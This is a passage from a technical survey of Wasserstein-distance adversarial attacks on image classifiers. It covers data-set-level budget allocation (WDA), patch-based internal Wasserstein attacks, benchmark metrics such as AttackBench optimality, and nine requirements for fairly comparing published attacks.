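Bertolace and colleagues address the same waste of perturbation budget by changing the objective with an entropic regularisation, which penalises attacks that mainly raise the loss of images the classifier already gets wrong. Le and colleagues instead use a loss to search for adversarial points, but not to decide how to allocate the budget.

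### Collecting points, then allocating probability

Their method, the Wasserstein distributional attack (WDA), builds a list of candidate points for each image, starting with the image itself. Any existing attack can add points, including minimum-norm attacks such as FMN. In the experiments, Le and colleagues ran each existing attack at the budget ε and again at 4ε, since a shared budget may move some images well beyond ε. For every misclassified point found, they also ran twelve steps of bisection along the straight line back to the original image, which gives a second misclassified point, usually much closer to the original.

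They also designed their own search, which works as follows for an ℓ∞ cost:

1. Pick the rival labels with the highest scores: 3 for CIFAR-10, 5 for CIFAR-100 and 10 for ImageNet.
2. For each rival, take up to 16 signed gradient steps of length ε/4 that raise its score relative to the true label's.
3. When the label flips, bisect eight times between the last correct point and the first wrong one.
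4. Keep the closest misclassified point found for any rival.

A linear program then allocates probability. Let w_nz be the probability that moves from image n to candidate z, d_nz the distance between them, and e_nz equal to 1 if the classifier gets z wrong and 0 otherwise. WDA solves

maximise Σ w_nz e_nz over all w ≥ 0,

subject to Σ_z w_nz = 1/N for every n, and Σ w_nz d_nz^p ≤ ε^p.

This program has the same form as a transport plan with fixed row sums and a cap on total cost, except that the rows are images instead of pixels. All misclassified candidates count equally, so only the closest one for each image matters, and the sorting rule from the three-image example gives the solution. At most one image's probability needs to be split. For p = ∞, the program reduces to checking whether each image has a misclassified candidate within ε.

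As with per-image attacks, the accuracy that remains after the attack is only an upper bound on robust accuracy. The bound is tighter when the candidates lie closer to the nearest misclassified points.

### What the allocation added

Le and colleagues tested 18 networks from RobustBench: ten for CIFAR-10, four for CIFAR-100 and four for ImageNet, including a Swin-L vision transformer. They used all 10,000 test images for each CIFAR data set and 5,000 validation images for ImageNet. The ℓ∞ budgets were 8/255 for CIFAR and 4/255 for ImageNet. The table gives percentage accuracy at p = 2, averaged over the networks for each data set. "Direct" means each image moves to the single point W-PGD returns for it.

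| Data set | W-PGD, direct | W-PGD points in WDA | WDA with its own search |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 45.6 | 33.6 | 29.5 |
| CIFAR-100 | 23.2 | 14.2 | 9.1 |
| ImageNet | 35.1 | 25.1 | 17.7 |

Passing W-PGD's points through WDA lowered accuracy by 9 to 12 percentage points on average, and the new search lowered it by another 4 to 7. At p = 2, the new search gave the lowest accuracy on all 18 networks. At p = 1, MM, an attack that minimizes the margin under a fixed budget, supplied slightly better points on CIFAR-100, reducing accuracy to 2.4%, compared with 2.8% for the new search.

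The first improvement cannot be attributed to the linear program alone, because WDA also used points from attacks at 4ε and the bisected points, and direct W-PGD used neither. In a separate test across four existing attacks, adding bisection alone lowered average accuracy by 3 to 20 percentage points at p = 1 and 2. Much of the gain therefore comes from not overshooting the decision boundary, which saves budget for other images.

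At p = ∞, one image cannot use budget left over from another, and the advantage disappears. WDA and direct use of the same attack differed by at most 0.06 percentage points wherever both results were available. AutoAttack was also stronger than the new search at p = ∞ on one CIFAR-10 ResNet-18, where its points reduced accuracy to 55.5%, compared with 58.5% for the new search. At p = 2, the new search was stronger, reducing accuracy to 25.2%, compared with 35.0% for AutoAttack's points, and it took 4 minutes instead of 104.

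This test also includes two of the networks that Bai and colleagues fine-tuned in 2025, in their original state. Both were trained on 20 million synthetic images. Under the shared budget, the training paper reports accuracies of 53.2% and 52.1% for the original networks, and 58.0% and 55.9% after fine-tuning. WDA reduces the original networks' accuracies to 35.2% and 34.7%. The fine-tuned versions have not been tested against WDA, so fine-tuning may have helped by more or less than the training results suggest.

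WDA needs only a distance and a predicted label for each candidate, so the cost between two images could be the pixel-based Wasserstein distance. Dual projection could supply the candidates. Bisection would also work, because an even mixture of the original and the attacked image is half as far from the original in Wasserstein distance as the attacked image is. Le and colleagues tested only ℓ∞ costs, so the strength of such a combined attack is unknown.

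### Matching patches inside an image

Another kind of Wasserstein attack compares the patches of individual images. In *Internal Wasserstein Distance for Adversarial Attack and Defense*, Wang, Cao and colleagues (2021) cut both images into small patches at several scales and treat each image as a collection of patches. The internal Wasserstein distance is the lowest average difference in pixel values over all ways of matching one collection to the other, regardless of where the patches sit in the images.

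The internal distance can rank two perturbations in the opposite order from pixel transport. For example, a row of four pixels, (1, 0, 0, 0), can be divided into two patches of two. Swapping the patches gives (0, 0, 1, 0), which moves all the mass two pixels but has an internal distance of 0. Shifting the bright pixel by one place, to (0, 1, 0, 0), has an internal distance of 1.

Computing the best matching inside an attack is hard, so Wang and colleagues train two networks for each image. A generator produces altered images, and a discriminator estimates their patch distance from the original. The generator learns to lower this estimate while pushing the classifier towards a wrong label. Altered pictures of a volcano may show several volcanoes, with positions and sizes that differ from the original.

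On ImageNet, the patch attack fooled an adversarially trained ResNet-101 on every image tested, while Wu and colleagues' Frank–Wolfe attack succeeded on 74.6%. The patch attack has no hard limit on the distance, so this result does not show that it is stronger within a given budget. Wang and colleagues aimed to keep the altered images visually similar across attacks instead of equalising a measured distance. They report internal distances close to zero for their images, but a low value guarantees only that the patches match, which can happen even when the scene has been rearranged.

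## How attacks are compared

### Measures of strength and cost

The simplest measure of an attack's strength is adversarial accuracy at one radius. The success rate is the share of images the network misclassifies under attack, and it depends on whether images misclassified before the attack are counted. On the ImageNet sample of Wu and colleagues, the network classifies 72 of 100 photographs correctly without an attack and 7 under dual projection at a radius of 0.005. The success rate is 93% if the 28 original mistakes count as successes and 90% (65 of 72) if they are left out.

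A curve of accuracy against radius contains much more information than a single summary number, and a minimum-norm attack produces the curve in one run. The median smallest radius that causes misclassification is the radius at which the curve falls to 50%, and the mean is the area under the curve.

These measures can disagree. In an invented example, two models each classify five images correctly. The smallest radii at which the attack succeeds, in thousandths, are 1, 1, 6, 7 and 7 for model A and 4, 5, 5, 5 and 6 for model B.

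| Measure | Model A | Model B | More robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy at 0.003 | 60% | 100% | B |
| Accuracy at 0.005 | 60% | 20% | A |
| Median smallest radius | 0.006 | 0.005 | A |
| Mean smallest radius | 0.0044 | 0.0050 | B |

Only the full curve shows that model A has two very fragile images and three robust ones, while model B's images all fail at about the same radius.

The mean is also misleading when it leaves out the images on which an attack fails. Suppose attack P fools a model on all five images, at radii of 0.002, 0.003, 0.004, 0.009 and 0.012. Attack Q succeeds on the first three at 0.003, 0.004 and 0.005, and fails on the last two. Q does worse on every image, but its mean over successful images is 0.004, compared with 0.006 for P. A median that counts failures as infinite ranks the attacks correctly, with 0.004 for P and 0.005 for Q.

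An attack's computation is usually measured in queries. A query is one forward or one backward pass through the model, so a PGD step normally uses two. Query counts include most of the computation in an ℓp attack, but they omit the projection, which can take up most of the running time of a Wasserstein attack. For example, the flow attack of Wegel and colleagues was far faster than projected Sinkhorn at the same iteration limit. Running time includes the projection but depends on the hardware, so a comparison of Wasserstein attacks needs both figures.

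### Equal budgets for ℓp attacks

Research on ℓp attacks has had the same problems on a larger scale. In *Evaluating the Evaluators* (2025), Cinà, Pintor and colleagues blame mismatched models, unverified implementations and uneven computational budgets for a false sense of security about defences. *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark from an overlapping group, addresses all three problems. It tests 102 implementations of 20 attacks on five CIFAR-10 models and four ImageNet models, but omits some of the weaker ones for ImageNet.

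AttackBench counts an attack's queries to the model and stops the attack after 2,000 per image, enough for 1,000 ordinary PGD steps. It keeps the closest adversarial example found at any point in the run, whereas many implementations return only the last one. For fixed-budget attacks, it also searches for the smallest perturbation budget at which the attack succeeds.

The benchmark also needs a standard to measure attacks against, since nobody knows the true smallest perturbations. It takes the smallest distance that any tested attack found for each image and draws the accuracy curve for those distances. This is the best-known reference curve. Let a be the model's accuracy without an attack, ε₀ the distance at which the reference curve reaches zero, A the area under an attack's own curve up to ε₀, and A* the area under the reference curve. The attack's optimality is

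(aε₀ − A) / (aε₀ − A*).

An attack's optimality is 1 if it matches the best distance on every image and 0 if it never succeeds within ε₀. In the example of attacks P and Q, P supplies the whole reference curve, so ε₀ is 12 and A* is 6 (in thousandths). Q's two failures count as 12 each, so its area is 7.2 and its optimality is (12 − 7.2)/(12 − 6), or 0.8. Optimality therefore penalises failures, which the mean over successful images leaves out.

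The reference is built from a set of attacks, so if all of them miss the same adversarial examples, the best attack still scores close to 1. A Wasserstein benchmark built only from attacks that use entropic projection would have this weakness on Wong and colleagues' defended MNIST network, which resists diffuse changes but not concentrated ones.

Cinà and colleagues found large differences between implementations of the same attack. For APGD, a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size, the original code scored 90.9% under an ℓ1 budget on CIFAR-10, while the version in the ART library scored about 26%. ART defaults to five random starts instead of one, which uses up the queries before the search reaches small budgets. Under an ℓ2 budget on ImageNet, the original code scored 36.2%, while another library's version, which uses a different loss by default, scored 95.9%. Some other implementations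 crashed because of coding errors.

Wasserstein attacks show a milder case of this. Wong and colleagues reported that their attack fooled a standard MNIST classifier on about half of the digits at a radius of 0.5. When Wu and colleagues reran the attack with the same regularisation on a classifier from the same source, it succeeded on about 60% of the digits. The original procedure raises the radius as it runs and has taken only about 60 steps when it reaches 0.5, which may explain the difference.

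Nearly all of the best ℓp attacks normalise or project the gradient, so its size does not determine the step size, and none of the top-ranked attacks uses a fixed step size. The Wasserstein PGD attacks of 2019 and 2020 mostly kept the step fixed at a given radius, so a shrinking step is an obvious improvement to try.

### The case against a single radius

*Adversarial Frontiers* (July 2026) applies the same approach to defences. It tests 20 defended networks for CIFAR-10 and 10 for ImageNet, using 1,000 images for each combination of network and norm. It mainly criticises ranking defences at a single budget with AutoAttack, a fixed sequence of four attacks.

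The ranking of two networks can change with the perturbation budget. On CIFAR-10, at the standard ℓ2 budget of 0.5, AutoAttack leaves 71.1% accuracy for a network trained against ℓ∞ attacks and 58.9% for one trained against ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ attacks together. Their accuracy curves cross at larger budgets, and over the whole range the second network scores slightly higher on the Defense Optimality Index, with 60.4% against 59.5%. This index divides the area under a network's curve by the area under an ideal curve, which uses the most robust network's distance for each image.

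Changing the budget also changes the ranking of many other networks. Under ℓ2 budgets on CIFAR-10, 17 of the 20 networks move by at least five places over the range tested. Under ℓ∞ budgets on ImageNet, all 10 move by at least two. Some of these moves mean little because many networks are nearly tied. For example, at the standard ℓ2 budget, five of the CIFAR-10 networks lie within 1.6 points of one another. The index does not require choosing a budget, but like the mean in the example with models A and B, it does not show whether a network is strong at small radii or large ones, which may matter more than the average.

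The paper estimates the curves with ensembles of minimum-norm attacks that use up to 4,000, 8,000 or 12,000 queries per image. The selection starts with no attacks and repeatedly gives more queries to whichever attack raises average optimality most per added query. This selection uses 17 of the networks, leaving the other 13 for testing.

On those 13 networks, the largest ensemble matched or beat AutoAttack's optimality on all of them under ℓ1 budgets, on 12 under ℓ2 and on 10 under ℓ∞. The ensemble could use more queries than AutoAttack, which never used more than about 7,000 on these networks at the standard budgets. The extra queries cannot explain the whole lead, since the 4,000-query ensemble also matched or beat AutoAttack on 12 networks under ℓ2. The comparison is approximate, because AutoAttack gives only one point per run and the paper had to interpolate its curve from ten budgets.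 At the standard ℓ∞ budget alone, AutoAttack was slightly stronger on most networks.

A larger ensemble can only lower a network's curve, so a new defence can be given a quick first test. If the new defence's curve after 4,000 queries lies below an established defence's curve after 12,000, more queries from the same ensembles cannot reverse the order, though a stronger attack from outside them could. For example, at a radius of 0.2, projected Sinkhorn leaves Wong's defended MNIST network slightly ahead of the standard one, at 92.4% against 91.2%. Dual projection reverses the order, leaving the defended network at 0.8% and the standard one at 13.3%.

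### Coverage of Wasserstein budgets

None of the public benchmarks discussed here covers a per-image Wasserstein budget. AttackBench and *Adversarial Frontiers* test ℓ0, ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ perturbations. AutoAttack is the baseline for ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞, and RobustBench uses it to rank models under ℓ2 and ℓ∞ budgets. *Wasserstein Robust Classification Error* tests networks from RobustBench under a Wasserstein budget, but that budget covers a whole data set.

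The methods would transfer fairly easily to Wasserstein attacks, because the reference curve and the ensembles require only a distance for each image from each attack. Dual projection, Frank–Wolfe and the attack of Hu and colleagues could form the first pool. The benchmark would have to compute distances with a linear program instead of a norm, and measure projection time as well as the number of queries.

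AttackBench records an attack's success rate with no limit on the size of the perturbation, where a rate below 100% suggests a faulty attack. This check would need a different interpretation under a Wasserstein budget, because even a perfect attack may fail at every radius. It cannot change an entirely white image, for example, and a transport window limits how far it can move mass.

### Requirements for a fair Wasserstein comparison

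The published record suggests nine requirements, each of which would have prevented a known problem.

1. Define the distance and its normalisation, including how it treats colour. Hu and colleagues and Wu and colleagues treat colour channels differently, and the scale of Hu's CIFAR-10 radii is ambiguous.
2. Use the same transport window for every attack. A 3×3 window clearly weakened Wong and colleagues' attack on one MNIST model, so a difference in windows could look like a difference between algorithms.
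3. Check the distance of the final images independently. Projected Sinkhorn used little of its budget, while clipping pushed the images of a stronger attack over theirs. A linear program gives the exact distance for small images. For an ImageNet photograph, the full program is impractically large, but checking the row sums, column sums and cost of the attack's own plan is enough to prove that the image is within budget.
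4. Keep the total mass of each channel fixed. Without this rule, an attacker can fool a classifier by dimming the image, at a distance of zero.
5. Keep every pixel between 0 and 1 without deleting mass. Wu's attacks look stronger without this limit, especially on MNIST.
6. Tune the steps of every attack with equal care. Wu and colleagues tried several step sizes with both projections but left projected Sinkhorn with the weaker sign step. AttackBench instead runs every attack with its default settings, which treats them equally but rewards good defaults.
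7. Give every attack the same number of queries at each radius, and report the total running time. On CIFAR-10, Hu's schedule takes far fewer steps than Wong's to reach the same small radius.
8. Test enough images. Wu's 100 ImageNet photographs are too few to separate dual projection from Frank–Wolfe. With 1,000, a measured accuracy of 7% would put the true value between about 5.6% and 8.8%. Every attack should also get the same images, which was probably not the case in Wu's ImageNet test.
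9. Count each adversarial example at all larger radii. Otherwise measured accuracy can rise with the radius, as it did under the repaired Frank–Wolfe attack.

### How the published studies measure up

No study from 2019 or 2020 meets all nine requirements.

| Requirement | Wong and colleagues | Hu and colleagues | Wu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance and normalisation | yes | partly | yes |
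| Same window | yes | unclear | yes |
| Independent distance check | no | no | 100 digits |
| Fixed mass | no | total, within 1% | yes |
| Pixel range | by clipping | yes | own attacks only |
| Equal tuning | one attack only | mostly | partly |
| Common budget | one attack only | partly | partly |
| Enough images | yes | yes | not on ImageNet |
| Accuracy never rises | yes | yes | no |

Wong and colleagues test a single attack, so the rules on equal treatment hardly apply. They rely on the constraints in their projection to keep images within budget, but clipping can break those constraints. Hu and colleagues check the transport cost and the total mass inside the projection, which is a useful safeguard but not an independent one. In their ablation, the sign step and the ℓ2 step are nearly the same size, but the starting radii seem to differ between attacks. They time complete attacks on one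 type of graphics processor. Wu and colleagues check validity best, though only on 100 digits and at one radius. They plot accuracy against attack steps, but they time single iterations of the projection instead of complete attacks.

Both 2020 studies attacked Wong's defended CIFAR-10 network, but their results are hard to compare directly. Hu's table lists radii multiplied by a pixel count, and the column heading can be read to mean a count of either 3,072 or 1,024. At a radius of 0.005, dual projection leaves the network with 42.2% accuracy. Interpolating Hu's results at the same radius gives an accuracy of about 63% if the count is 3,072 and about 76% if it is 1,024. Dual projection therefore lowers accuracy by about 21 points more than Hu's attack under the first reading and about 34 points more under the second.

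Even the smaller lead might not reflect a better algorithm. If Hu's code adds up the three channel distances, the same ε allows roughly a third as much movement in an image with balanced colours. Hu's attack had also probably taken only five steps at that radius. Either difference, or the entropic projection, could account for much of the gap.

Even on MNIST, which has no colour channels and an unambiguous pixel count, no single ranking of attacks holds for every network. Hu's attack roughly matches dual projection on a standard network but is far weaker on Wong's defended network. AttackBench averages its scores over several models to avoid depending on a single network.

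Researchers could use the released code and models to compare the three attacks directly. They would run each attack on the same networks with the same query limit, save every adversarial image, and measure the distances with one linear-programming solver. The smallest valid distance for each image would then give the first reference curve of best-known results for a Wasserstein budget.
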